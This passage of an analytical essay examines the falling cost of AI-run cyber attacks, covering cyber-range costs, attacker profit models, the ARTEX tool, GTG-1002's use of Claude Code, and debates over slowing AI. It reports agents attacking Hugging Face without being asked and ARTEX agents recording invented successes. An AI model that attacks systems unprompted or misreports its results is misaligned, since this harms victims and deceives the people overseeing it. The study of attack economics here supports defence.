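The estimate of threefold progress a year from algorithms comes from the last column. Hardware of a given performance gets about 30% cheaper each year, which alone cuts the price of inference by a factor of about 1.43. Dividing 4.6 by 1.43 leaves 3.2, which Gundlach and colleagues attribute to better algorithms, a category that includes better training data and model designs. They attribute the remaining difference between all models and open-weight ones to competition reducing sellers' margins. This difference was a factor of 2.5 on the mathematics test but only about 1.2 on the science test.

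These averages combine very different rates of decline. The price fell 31-fold a year among models in the highest band of science scores, but only 1.7-fold in the lowest band. If hacking follows the same pattern, the price of an attack that only the best models can carry out will fall much faster than the price of one that mediocre models have managed for years.

Over the same period, the cost of running the record-holding model rose between three- and 18-fold a year, depending on the benchmark. Larger models and longer reasoning more than cancelled the fall in token prices. This range is less certain than the fixed-capability figures because only five to seven models per benchmark were at the frontier. On the science test, about half the apparent progress was associated with higher spending. Spending made much less difference on the other two, so some capability gains cost the buyer almost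 nothing extra.

### Why earlier estimates were much higher

In 2025, Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that the price of a fixed level of performance was falling by a factor of 10 to 1,000 a year. Gundlach and colleagues attribute the gap partly to the earlier work's use of prices per token, because recent models, especially reasoning models, use more tokens. If a new model's tokens cost a hundredth as much but it needs ten times as many for the same task, the price per token falls 100-fold but the price of the task falls only tenfold.

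The earlier study also had far fewer models for each benchmark. It started in 2023, when the market was new and prices may have been falling unusually fast. Another group, Erol and colleagues, had counted the whole cost of a correct answer and found that it fell by a factor of 24.5 a year on one mathematics test and 3.2 a year on another, much closer to the new figures.

None of the three benchmarks in *The Price of Progress* tests hacking. The closest is SWE-bench Verified, which tests programming, but its data are the weakest, with an interval that ranges from a 32-fold yearly fall in price to a rise. An attack on a network also takes far longer than a science question, and the agent may spend most of its tokens re-reading its own earlier work. A five- to tenfold yearly fall in price is still a reasonable starting guess for cyber attacks, but we need prices from cyber tests to check it.

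### From 73.1 million tokens to $168

The clearest recent figures come from Zero Energy, AISI's hardest cyber range. Help Net Security reports that the median successful run cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra. The newer model's fastest run cost about $50, according to Engadget. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded on every attempt, so $168 was its median cost per attempt as well as per success. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded, so no cost per success can be calculated for it.

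GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens at an average price of $2.30 per million. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* lists much higher main prices, $8 per million tokens of input and $40 per million of output. The average is lower because cached input costs only $0.40 per million. At each step, an agent sends the model the record of what it has done so far, and the seller can store its processing of that text and charge much less when the agent sends it again.

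At the full input price, 73.1 million tokens would have cost at least $585. To get down to $168 at these list prices, between 75% and 95% of the tokens must have been cached. This split, for example, fits the total:

| Kind of token | Millions | Price per million | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cached input | 65.4 | $0.40 | $26 |
| New input | 5.2 | $8 | $42 |
| Output | 2.5 | $40 | $100 |
| Total | 73.1 | $2.30 on average | $168 |

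In this example split, output makes up 3% of the tokens but 60% of the cost, so the number of tokens is a poor guide to the total cost. The real split may differ, and the median cost and the median token count may come from different runs.

Lower token prices explain part of the drop from $429 to $168. OpenAI cut input and output prices by 20% between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, and the cached-input price by 60%. GPT-6 Astra must therefore have cost $10 per million input tokens, $1 per million cached tokens and $50 per million output tokens. At those prices, GPT-6.2 Astra's 73.1 million tokens would have cost about $240, whatever the split among the three types. The price cuts account for a factor of about 1.4, and the remaining factor of 1.8 must come from GPT-6.2 Astra using fewer tokens or a cheaper mix of them.

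Outside testers measured smaller savings on other kinds of work. Artificial Analysis found that the cost per task on its general index fell from $6.24 to $4.00, and Vals AI, another testing company, measured a fall from $21.28 to $10.68, according to 24-ore's *Testet e pavarura*. OpenAI had advertised less than a third of the old cost on some professional and scientific tests. On Zero Energy, the cost fell to 39% of its old level, which is between the independent figures and OpenAI's.

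### The same hacking work from cheaper models

An attempt at AISI's earlier range, The Last Ones, cost about $85 (roughly £65) with Opus 4.5 or 4.6. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy, a harder range, cost twice as much, and its average price per token was almost three times as high. But GPT-6.2 Astra finished Zero Energy every time, while neither Opus model ever finished The Last Ones. Comparing price per token or per attempt suggests that AI-run attacks have become more expensive only because it ignores whether the attempts succeeded.

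Just under seven months after Opus 4.5, GLM-5.2 got as far through The Last Ones for $46 per attempt instead of $85. That is a 1.8-fold drop in price, or nearly threefold a year if it continued. V4-Pro's attempts cost $1.19 each but got less far, so their price isn't a fair comparison.

On shorter tasks, V4-Pro is a real bargain. AISI compared costs on tasks that both models in a pair solved every time:

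- Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, and GLM-5.2, which came out four months later, cost $6.12.
- Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, and V4-Pro, five months later, cost $0.28.

The price fell by a factor of 2.5 in the first pair and 45 in the second. The second figure is a poor basis for a yearly rate because it mostly reflects the difference between two companies' prices at one moment. The following month, DeepSeek raised V4-Pro's peak output price about four and a half times. If its other prices rose in proportion, the $0.28 task would have cost $1.27, which is still a tenth of the price with Opus 4.5.

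Both pairs may overstate how fast the fixed-capability price falls. That price is the lowest at which any model on the market can do the tasks, and a model cheaper than Opus may already have been able to do them when Opus came out. AISI also used advertised prices for the open-weight models but ran them through other providers, so its actual costs may have differed.

On OpenAI's internal test of exploit writing, GPT-6 Astra ran its own code on the target in 31.5% of attempts. GPT-6.2 Sol, the smaller of the two November models, did so in 50.5%, according to 24-ore. Sol's tokens cost $2 per million for input and $10 per million for output, a fifth of GPT-6 Astra's prices. Unless Sol used far more tokens, a better result on this test became several times cheaper from one generation to the next.

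### Paying for failed attempts

Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking ability, argues for measuring cost per success in *When Success Rates Mislead*. It had a leading model from late 2025 attempt a challenge about the misuse of encryption. Each run cost $3.81 on average and 1.7% succeeded, so a success cost $224. A harder challenge, which involved spreading through a network and exploiting a publicly known flaw, cost $40.18 per run and had a 4.16% success rate, or $965 per success.

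Successful runs cost only $2.87 and $7.15 on average, because the model stopped when it reached its goal, while failed runs often continued to the limit. Reports that an AI broke into something "for $3" may therefore leave out nearly all of the total cost.

The cost per success is also an average. An attacker with $224 to spend on the first challenge could afford 59 runs, and if the runs are independent, there would still be a 36% chance of all of them failing. To be 95% sure of a success, the attacker would need about 175 runs, costing $667. Many criminals could afford that, but the calculation only works if failed attempts do not alert the victim or close the way in. For this reason, Irregular excludes attacks on a particular, well-defended target, where the chance of succeeding within a few attempts matters more than the cost.

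Retrying also achieves nothing if the model has no chance of success. According to the blog essay *Failure got cheap*, the open-weight model Kimi K3 succeeded in 32% of the exploit-writing tests in the ExploitBench benchmark in July 2026. But it failed in all 41 samples on the most serious outcome, running the attacker's own code, whereas frontier models succeeded in 20 of 41. Kimi K3 would not have been the cheaper choice for that task at any token price.

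A more expensive model can make an attack cheaper if it succeeds more often. The essay also reports that Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits for the Firefox browser in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. If both models made the same number of attempts, Mythos Preview could have cost up to 90 times as much per attempt and still produced cheaper exploits.

The cost comparison between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol is closer. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware with no planted flaws, while Sol solved 34. It also reports that Astra's successful runs were substantially cheaper, assuming the same price per token. But Astra's tokens cost 2.5 times as much, according to the web hosting company Falcon Internet. If the two models had used the same number of tokens per challenge, Astra would have cost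 2.5 times as much overall and solved about 2.5 times as many challenges, so the cost per solved challenge would have been about the same. To be cheaper on a challenge that both could solve, Astra had to use less than 40% as many tokens as Sol.

### What AI-found exploits have cost

*Failure got cheap* collects the costs Anthropic has given for two results from Mythos Preview. The model found a flaw in the operating system OpenBSD that had gone unnoticed for 27 years and lets an attacker knock a machine offline. The search took about 1,000 runs and cost less than $20,000, or about $20 per run at most. Nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed, so the $20,000 total is the better guide to the price of such a search. The model also turned a known flaw in Linux into a working exploit in about a day, for under $2,000.

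People often compare these sums with the prices of exploits. Code that exploits an unknown flaw in a browser can cost from a few hundred thousand to several million dollars, according to the defence think tank RUSI, and one broker offers up to $7 million for a complete attack on an iPhone. The essay even describes costs collapsing by a factor of 1,000.

That comparison exaggerates the fall. Crashing an OpenBSD machine is worth much less to an attacker than taking over a phone, and the Linux exploit started from a flaw someone had already found. A broker's price also reflects how much governments will pay for a rare and reliable tool, and that may be many times what the tool cost to make. Breaking into a phone or browser usually takes several exploits in sequence. GPT-6 Astra exploited a new flaw in a common browser, but Irregular had switched off the browser's sandbox, the barrier that confines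 malicious code. A real attacker would have needed another exploit to get past it.

If a complete exploit took ten searches as expensive as the OpenBSD one, the AI would cost $200,000, which is still less than the price of the cheapest browser exploits in RUSI's range. It is unknown whether ten searches would be enough, and neither GPT-6 Astra nor GPT-5.6 Sol solved any challenges in Irregular's hardest category.

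### What larger token budgets buy

An attacker can also spend more on each attempt. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI and Irregular gave models much larger token budgets than testers usually allow. Models from November 2025 onwards made better use of the extra tokens than older models. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when AISI raised the limit from 10 million tokens to 50 million.

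Each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In an example from AISI, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with two million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. That increase in tokens is between four and five doublings, so each doubling adds a little over five points. The first doubling requires two million more tokens, while going from 25 million to 50 million requires 25 million more for the same gain.

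If each short attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, at least one of 25 would succeed 72% of the time, compared with 30% for a single long attempt. But a 5% average may mean that the model always solves one task in 20 and never solves the rest. Repeating the short attempts would then solve no additional tasks, while a longer attempt might. A larger budget is therefore most useful for attacks that need many steps, where a short run ends before the model can make progress.

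The cost per success first falls and then rises as the budget grows. With a tiny budget almost nothing succeeds, and with a huge one the attacker pays for long runs that went wrong hours ago. If the success rate rises with the logarithm of the budget and every run uses its whole allowance, the cost per success is proportional to

B / ln(B/B₀)

where *B* is the budget and *B₀* is the largest budget at which the model never succeeds. This is lowest when *B* is about 2.7 times *B₀*. In practice successful runs stop early, which makes somewhat larger budgets worthwhile. Both organisations found the expected dip when they plotted their own results for difficult tasks.

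With runs limited to 50 million tokens, AISI paid about $10 for an average run and less than $60 for the most expensive. But users have a reason to buy more tokens when a model can make good use of them, so the price of a run with a frontier model can keep rising even as each token gets cheaper.

### Do list prices reflect real costs?

A model's list price may be lower than the cost of running it, if investors are paying the difference to win customers, or it may be much higher. An attacker's costs would jump if a subsidy ended, but prices alone don't show whether there is one.

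Open-weight models provide the best indirect evidence on whether prices are falling because frontier developers sell at a loss. A hosting company sells access to an open-weight model that someone else paid to train, and it competes with others selling the same model. Prices for these models still fell by a factor of more than four and a half a year in the data from Gundlach and colleagues, so frontier developers' losses cannot explain most of the decline. Hosting companies may also sell at a loss, though, and the study excluded only offers that were completely free.

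Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, argues that some prices have been far above cost. OpenAI was charging $15 per million input tokens for its reasoning model o1 when DeepSeek launched a rival, R1, at $0.55. Du concludes that OpenAI's premium came from market power, since no company could profitably charge $0.55 if reasoning were inherently expensive. This assumes that DeepSeek was making a profit. DeepSeek raised the price of V4-Pro sharply in August 2026, but that does not show whether its earlier prices were below cost.

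Investors could also be paying for training while customers cover the cost of inference. Du finds that when a model costs 1% more to train, its developer charges only about 0.4% more for its tokens, though this estimate is based on 18 models and is barely statistically significant. Du attributes this to sellers spreading the training cost over more customers, but the same pattern would appear if investors covered part of it. If investors stopped, a developer might be unable to afford its next model but could keep selling the current one at the same price. Ending a subsidy would make today's attacks more expensive only if it had covered inference itself.

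Even a large subsidy of that kind would have a limited effect on the trend. If GPT-6.2 Astra's tokens really cost five times their list price, the median Zero Energy run would cost $840. With prices falling fivefold to tenfold a year, that increase would be offset in eight months to a year.

The list prices of top models showed no steady trend in 2026. OpenAI charged $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Falcon Internet, then $10 and $50 for GPT-6 Astra, and then $8 and $40 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Du likewise finds no clear trend for flagship models in data from 2020 to early 2026, although the price of cheap models halved every 1.1 years and that of mid-priced models every 1.55 years. But Du defines a flagship as any model that costs more than $5 per million input tokens, so a model whose price falls to $5 or less leaves the category. The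 lack of a trend in premium prices is therefore compatible with a rapid fall in the price of any particular ability.

Many attackers do not pay list prices. In November 2026 the NCSC said that attacks with AI agents had increased significantly since September, according to O Liberal's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro*. It said the attackers were using cheap open-weight models or buying access to commercial ones from illegal resellers. The flaws they exploited were not new and their tools were common, but they could now attack more quickly and persistently at low cost. For attacks like these, the fixed-capability price matters much more than what OpenAI charges for its best model.

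## How much of an attacker's total cost can AI remove?

AI can do much of the skilled work in a cyber attack, but a criminal must still rent servers, collect the money and avoid arrest. Once an AI agent has replaced the hacker, each further cut in the price of AI saves less. The savings already seem large enough to change what attackers do. In 2026, criminals and spies began using a free AI attack tool within weeks of its release. The available figures don't show whether AI has increased the total number of attacks or the losses from them.

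### The attacker's profit

The formula from Carlini and colleagues subtracts only the cost of developing the exploit. A fuller version adds the cost of each attempt and the risk of arrest:

profit = N × (p × G − c) − F − q × L

*N* is the number of targets, *p* is the chance of success against each, and *G* is the revenue from each success. *c* is the average cost of an attempt, including the later cost of turning successes into money. *F* is the fixed cost of the campaign, such as writing or buying tools. *q* is the chance that the police catch the attacker, and *L* is what the attacker then loses.

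Cheaper AI lowers *c*, but better AI can change the other terms too. For example, it raises *p* by getting more people to click on phishing emails. Microsoft found that people were 4.5 times as likely to click on AI-generated phishing emails as on traditional ones, according to *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* (2026), an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS.

Carlini and colleagues showed how AI could raise *G*. They had language models search half a million emails sent and received by 150 employees of the energy company Enron. One model found over 600 passwords, and more than 95% of its finds were correct, compared with just over 300 passwords and just under 70% for a conventional scanner. A model also found material for blackmail without human help, including an executive's affair with another employee. The scanner cost $1.50 to run, and the cheapest models cost $60 to $100, or at most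 67 cents per employee. For an attacker looking only for passwords, the model was the better choice if each password was worth more than 40 cents.

AI could raise or lower *q*. CSIS points out that AI-written code and emails lack the personal habits that investigators use to recognise a group. But attackers who use a commercial model give its developer a chance to observe what they are doing.

### When AI gets ten times cheaper

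Suppose that two criminals each attack 1,000 companies, spend $90 per company on AI and succeed against 20. One resells stolen passwords for $6,000 per victim and has few other costs. The other is a ransomware gang that collects $100,000 per victim, of which it pays $12,000 to negotiators and 30% to money launderers. The price of AI then falls tenfold. These figures are invented and leave out fixed costs and the risk of arrest.

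| | Password thief, before | After | Ransomware gang, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | $90,000 | $9,000 | $90,000 | $9,000 |
| Servers and stolen logins | $10,000 | $10,000 | $70,000 | $70,000 |
| Negotiation | none | none | $240,000 | $240,000 |
| Money laundering | none | none | $600,000 | $600,000 |
| Total cost | $100,000 | $19,000 | $1,000,000 | $919,000 |
| Takings | $120,000 | $120,000 | $2,000,000 | $2,000,000 |
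| Profit | $20,000 | $101,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,081,000 |

Both save $81,000, but the thief's total cost falls by 81% and the gang's by only 8%. Even if AI were free, the gang's total cost would fall by 9%. In general, if AI makes up a share *s* of the total cost and its price falls by a factor of *k*, the new total cost is the original multiplied by (1 − *s* + *s*/*k*).

The thief also gains far more new targets than the gang does. At a 2% success rate, the smallest theft worth attempting falls from $5,000 to $950. The gang's smallest worthwhile ransom falls only from about $28,600 to $22,800, because the gang still has to pay its negotiators and launderers.

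If an AI model could also handle the negotiations for $100 per victim, the gang's threshold would drop to about $5,800. That is a much bigger change than the one from the tenfold price cut, and it comes from using AI for a new task. The same is true of hacking. If an agent does $2,000 of a hacker's work for $200, the attacker saves $1,800, and a tenfold fall in the agent's price would then save only $180 more. Once the AI bill is small, rising capability therefore probably affects attackers' total costs more than falling prices do.

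Some attackers make their victims pay for the AI they use, so lower AI prices don't reduce their costs. Amazon's decoy systems recorded a campaign in which ARTEX, the free attack tool, searched for the keys that customers use to pay for AI models. The attackers used the stolen keys to run the agents that searched for more keys, according to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks*.

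### Scalable and targeted attacks

Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research set out the older economics of cybercrime in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010). An attack is scalable if its cost hardly depends on how many people it hits. Mass phishing is scalable because sending a million emails costs little more than sending a thousand. Revenue grows in proportion to the number of targets while costs grow more slowly, so "you attack everyone as often as possible", as Herley put it in Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks*.

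A targeted attack takes effort for each victim, so the attacker reaches far fewer people than with an untargeted one and must choose victims worth much more than average. Herley pointed out that targeting works only if a few people hold most of the value and the attacker can see who they are. Carlini and colleagues argue that language models let attackers combine breadth, meaning many victims, with depth, meaning an attack tailored to each, instead of having to choose between them.

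But AI agents do not make targeted attacks scalable in Herley's sense, because attacking twice as many networks takes roughly twice as many tokens. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168. At that rate, attacking 10,000 similar networks would cost $1.7 million, so an attacker would still have to choose targets carefully.

Choosing targets also costs money. In *Security, Cybercrime and Scale*, Herley argued that many technically possible attacks make no economic sense because attackers need a cheap way to find viable targets in a large population. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), another Microsoft Research paper, gives the example of a bank customer whose account can be accessed with their dog's name. An attacker who knew customers' dogs' names might get into an occasional account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information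 is worth.

An AI agent could make that research much cheaper. Suppose one account in 10,000 opens this way and yields $300, so a million names bring in $30,000. If an agent finds each name for five cents, the attacker loses $20,000, and at one cent the attacker makes $20,000. *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (Herley, 2012) showed that as viable victims become rarer, the share of them an attacker can profitably pursue drops dramatically, because the attacker also pays for every attack that yields nothing. Cheaper attempts counteract this by making rare victims worth looking for.

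### Why small companies become worth attacking

Large ransoms could justify hiring skilled hackers long before AI. The casino operator Caesars paid $15 million in 2023 and the law firm Weil, Gotshal & Manges paid $19 million in 2026, according to Surnow's *Who Pays?*, another CSIS analysis. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance of $15 million is worth $15,000, enough to pay a hacker for a week or more.

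If an attack on a small company has a 5% chance of yielding a $20,000 payment, the attacker can expect $1,000 from it on average. That is less than the $2,000 cost of a hacker's time but more than the $200 cost of an AI agent. Small companies therefore become worth attacking with agents, for the same reason that little-used programs do.

These companies are also likely to be easier to break into. Surnow expects small and foreign firms to suffer the heaviest losses, since they cannot afford as much security and developers have mostly given large "critical" companies early access to the best defensive models. This prediction is based on incentives, and it could be wrong if attackers instead use cheaper agents to make more attempts on rich targets, which is also consistent with the cost arithmetic.

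### Will criminals trust unreliable agents?

The main reason to doubt that AI will spread quickly among criminals is that its output often contains mistakes. CSIS wrote in 2026, after Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview, that autonomous attacks remained "largely aspirational". Tools such as Xanthorox AI, which generates malicious code for as little as $300, often performed worse than advertised. Less skilled criminals often could not spot the errors, and experts still had to make the code work. CSIS therefore expected mid-tier groups, such as the ransomware gang Akira, to benefit most. These groups know enough to check a model's output but used to lack the staff to work at scale.

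Zhuo and colleagues reject this objection because attackers can afford to fail often when each attempt is cheap. In an example from Carlini and colleagues, a model reports flaws that do not exist and 10% of its exploits fail as a result, which reduces the attacker's takings by only 10%.

This reply is convincing when each failure does the attacker little harm and doesn't affect other attempts, as with a wrong password, but it is weaker when one mistake affects every victim. CSIS reports that two ransomware programs, FunkLocker and RALord, contained the same kind of encryption flaws because both drew on templates from WormGPT, a malicious AI tool. If such a flaw let victims recover their files without paying, the attacker would lose the ransom from all of them at once.

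We should therefore expect agents to spread first in work where the attacker can tell immediately whether an attempt worked, such as trying passwords or probing a website. People would keep control longer over tasks where mistakes are serious or hard to notice, such as writing an encryption program or choosing how to stay hidden in a well-defended network.

### What attackers have done with AI

The evidence from banned Claude accounts gives some support to both sides. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), the original account of Anthropic's study, reports that 80% of the 832 account holders had used Claude Code, an agentic programming tool, so unreliability had not put most of them off agents altogether. But few let the model make decisions inside a victim's network.

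The shift towards activity after the break-in was modest. From the first half of the year to the second, attempts to list the accounts on a victim's system rose by 8.9% and automated copying of data rose by 6.2%, while tool development fell by 12%. The share of risky actors rose more sharply, but Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain part of this. They also found only a weak correlation (0.28) between an actor's technical skill and the other parts of the risk score, and saw more low- and mid-skill actors using models in live operations, which is evidence against the view that only skilled groups can benefit.

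The highest-risk actor was GTG-1002, the group behind the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. It connected Claude Code to ordinary, freely available security-testing tools and had it scan targets, break in, move through networks and copy data. Claude Code chose many of its next steps without human direction. The group compromised government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. Dozens of medium-risk actors had used at least as many techniques as the group's 30, so GTG-1002 stood out because of the software that let the model link techniques together.

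GTG-1002 shows that a well-organised group could rely on an agent in 2025, but it is weak evidence about criminals' profits, because CSIS describes it as probably a Chinese state-sponsored group, and a spy agency's attacks don't need to pay for themselves. CSIS considers another case more typical, in which a single operator used Claude Code and ChatGPT to breach nine Mexican government agencies in 2025 and 2026. The models searched hundreds of servers and helped write exploits faster, but the operator directed every stage.

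Much stronger evidence of rapid adoption appeared in autumn 2026. A developer known as Autumn-27 had released ARTEX in July as a tool for testing one's own defences. It coordinates several agents and works with almost any model. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*, the FBI found that attackers had been using it since at least August and had sometimes gained privileged access in under three hours. The FBI said ARTEX let people with minimal expertise carry out sophisticated attacks and was especially effective against overlooked systems, such as supplier portals and old services. Most attackers used cheap Chinese models with it.

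ARTEX also worked against richer targets. In South Korea, attackers seeking money stole the personal information of about 67,000 people from financial institutions. The Vanguard USA reports that, according to the security company CrowdStrike, a Chinese group called Vapor Panda used ARTEX agents to breach about 140 targets in 11 days, or nearly 13 a day.

Other figures about ARTEX are easy to misread. IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* reports that attackers tried to sign in to more than 2,250 customer environments through a compromise involving ConnectWise, a software company. Some reports mistakenly said that the attackers gained access to that many. Researchers also found over 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet by early November, but nobody knows how many belonged to criminals. Amazon could not verify the successes that the agents recorded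 on systems outside its own monitoring, and the agents may have invented some of them, as they did with flaws.

That autumn, intruders also got into an unclassified CIA system for analysing public information, the FBI's National Crime Information Center and systems at the Department of Agriculture. Officials increasingly suspected hackers linked to China who used ARTEX, according to LB.ua's *ФБР попередило що хакери використовують штучний інтелект для автоматизації атак у США* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report. American agencies had not officially confirmed the Chinese link, and the full extent of the intrusions was still unknown in early December. These cases are weaker evidence about AI than the South Korean thefts, where the FBI identified the tool.

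In Britain, the attacks since September were what one would expect from cheap, unreliable agents. Attackers tried lists of weak passwords and misused the interfaces through which programs exchange data. UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* relays the NCSC's finding that they exploited shortcuts and neglected maintenance that had built up over years, without even relying on known but unpatched software flaws. Agents could find in minutes weaknesses that might have gone unnoticed for years.

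The slow-adoption objection was wrong about speed, since attackers were using agents within about a month of ARTEX's release, even though the agents still made many mistakes and a lot of noise. It was partly right about the kind of work, because attackers used the agents mostly to do familiar things faster.

### What the NCSC expects by 2028

The NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026) sets out projections to 2028. According to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, the NCSC already judged in June 2026 that attackers would probably use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale by 2028. The autumn attacks were an early, cruder version of this.

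Its annual report in November went further, calling it "highly likely" that financially motivated hackers would use AI-powered malicious software against British power stations, airports and hospitals by 2028, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Chief Warns of AI Ransomware Threat to UK Critical Infrastructure*. The report also predicted that Russia and China would use AI routinely in their cyber operations.

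This forecast is about the use of AI, and it could come true without any increase in the number of successful attacks. A gang that would have attacked a hospital anyway might use AI to do it. The forecast gives much stronger support to the claim that criminals will adopt AI than to any particular estimate of the damage.

### Have attacks and losses increased?

British figures do not show a rise in cyber incidents so far. The NCSC handled 429 incidents in the year to the end of August 2025, almost half of them nationally significant, according to TechRepublic's *‘A Call to Arms’ as UK Faces 50% Surge in Major Cyberattacks* (2025). ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* reports that 337 incidents needed the NCSC's support in the following year, 80 of them nationally significant. That looks like a fall of about a fifth in all incidents and more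 than half in the most serious ones. However, the NCSC may have defined or counted incidents differently in the two years, and the second year ended on 31 August 2026, just before the rise in attacks with AI agents.

By contrast, CrowdStrike counted 89% more attacks by adversaries that used AI in 2025 than in 2024, according to CSIS. But this count would rise as more groups started to use AI, even if the total number of attacks stayed the same, because it also includes those groups' ordinary attacks. Most of the attacks counted relied on existing methods.

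Losses are an even poorer guide, because a few huge thefts dominate them. CSIS cites the $2.02 billion in cryptocurrency that North Korea obtained in 2025 as a sign of how well its AI-assisted operations work. Surnow reports that North Korean hackers took $1.5 billion from one exchange, Bybit, that February. If the $2.02 billion includes that theft, one attack accounts for about three quarters of it, and the next year's total could fall sharply even if AI made every attack easier.

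Even a clear rise in attacks would not show that AI had caused it. In 2025, British officials attributed a surge in serious attacks to greater dependence on digital systems and more ransomware. Changes in reporting and detection can also affect the number of attacks recorded. To estimate AI's effect, we would need to know how many attacks the same people would have made without it.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of attack using four factors: the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the amount of damage. Nine security experts estimated how AI would change these factors for one kind of attack, and AI models playing the role of experts did the same for a wider set. In seven of the nine attack models, the AI systems of 2025 increased the expected harm, and all four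 factors contributed across the scenarios.

The human experts disagreed much more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about the chance of success. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. Cyber-range tests can narrow the uncertainty about success rates but cannot show how many people will decide to attack. To estimate that number, researchers would need counts of real attacks by method and victim size, recorded the same way before and after tools like ARTEX appeared. If cheap agents are driving a rise in attacks, it should be steepest among small companies and neglected systems.

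## Why do many hold that AI development will not be stopped?

People who think that nobody will stop AI development usually argue that any company or country that stopped would fall behind rivals that carried on. They add that too many people know how to build the models and that too much money depends on them. These are good reasons to doubt that anyone will stop alone, but a joint stop may still be possible, and governments have held back other valuable technologies. Defenders can prepare for stronger attacks without knowing whether development will stop, because some of the preparation would be useful even if it did.

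In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He wrote that the formula for building powerful AI is "incredibly simple", so if one company does not build it, others will do so nearly as fast. He argued that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would keep going, and that with trillions of dollars a year to be made, even the simplest restraints are politically difficult to impose.

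Eight months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. He said that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and he was alarmed that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without being asked to. He still did not propose halting training. His rivals were no less of a threat than before, but he now thought the danger from AI was greater. How "untenable" a slowdown is therefore seems to depend partly on how much people fear continuing without one.

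### Would a company that stopped lose to its rivals?

Tim Higgins of The Wall Street Journal, quoted in The Week's *Will we heed warnings and slow AI down?*, described Anthropic's position as a "classic prisoner's dilemma". If Anthropic alone slows down, it falls behind OpenAI. Financial Express's *Who will put on the brakes first?* makes the same point about OpenAI, which could lose its technological lead if it tested a model for six more months while Anthropic or Google continued at full speed.

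The companies' behaviour in September 2026 mostly fitted this description. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind agreed that AI was moving too fast, and the White House science adviser told the labs they were free to stop. Yet each lab was "still building what it says it fears", according to ChinaTechNews' *Everyone in AI wants to be stopped, so why is nobody stopping* (2026). OpenAI was a partial exception, having slowed its frontier development in August. The Times of Israel's *The problem with slowing down AI* reports that it also put off its share listing that year while it continued its safety work. A company can evidently accept some loss on its own, but OpenAI still released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

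In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace asked whether AI developers are really in a prisoner's dilemma. She imagined two players who each own ten units and must choose whether to build AI. Building uses up one unit, and a player who builds alone takes everything the other has. She then added a chance that building destroys everything both players own. The table shows one player's average gain or loss.

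| Chance that building destroys everything | Only you build | Neither builds | Both build | Only your rival builds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | +9 | 0 | −1 | −10 |
| 50% | −1 | 0 | −6 | −10 |
| 100% | −11 | 0 | −11 | −10 |

With no risk of destruction, the players face a prisoner's dilemma, in which building is the better choice whatever the rival does, but both end up worse off than if neither had built. At a 50% risk, the best choice is to do whatever the rival does. At 100%, neither has any reason to build. With these payoffs, building is always the better choice if the risk is below 45% and never if it is above 90%. Grace made the numbers up, so the thresholds are not real estimates, but the example shows that competition alone does not make a race rational.

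The first row probably fits cyber attacks best. When criminals use an AI model to break into a hospital, the hospital and its patients bear most of the loss, not the model's developer. Fear of such attacks therefore gives a developer much less reason to hold back than fear of its own destruction would.

But a government can change the payoffs. If it fined each builder ten units, building alone would bring −1 instead of +9, and building alongside a rival would bring −11, which is worse than the −10 from holding back while the rival builds. Neither player would then build. Financial Express similarly argues that a rule binding every frontier developer would keep safety from being a competitive disadvantage. Rivalry among companies is therefore a reason to expect voluntary restraint to fail, but it also gives them a reason to want a common rule.

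### Would a country that stopped lose to other countries?

A common rule for American companies would not bind Chinese ones. Republic World's *'WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!'* reproduces a post in which President Trump wrote those words and called the opposition to AI and data centres a "SICK conspiracy" that pleased only China. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a moratorium would make the United States lose its competitive edge, according to *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times that cites Reuters.

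Chinese officials and advisers have shown little interest in slowing AI development. Gao Wen, who sits on China's national advisory committee on AI strategy, told a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December 2026 that "development is paramount". *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gao opposed restrictions imposed "simply because of one concern or another" and wanted regulation to focus on making AI systems trustworthy.

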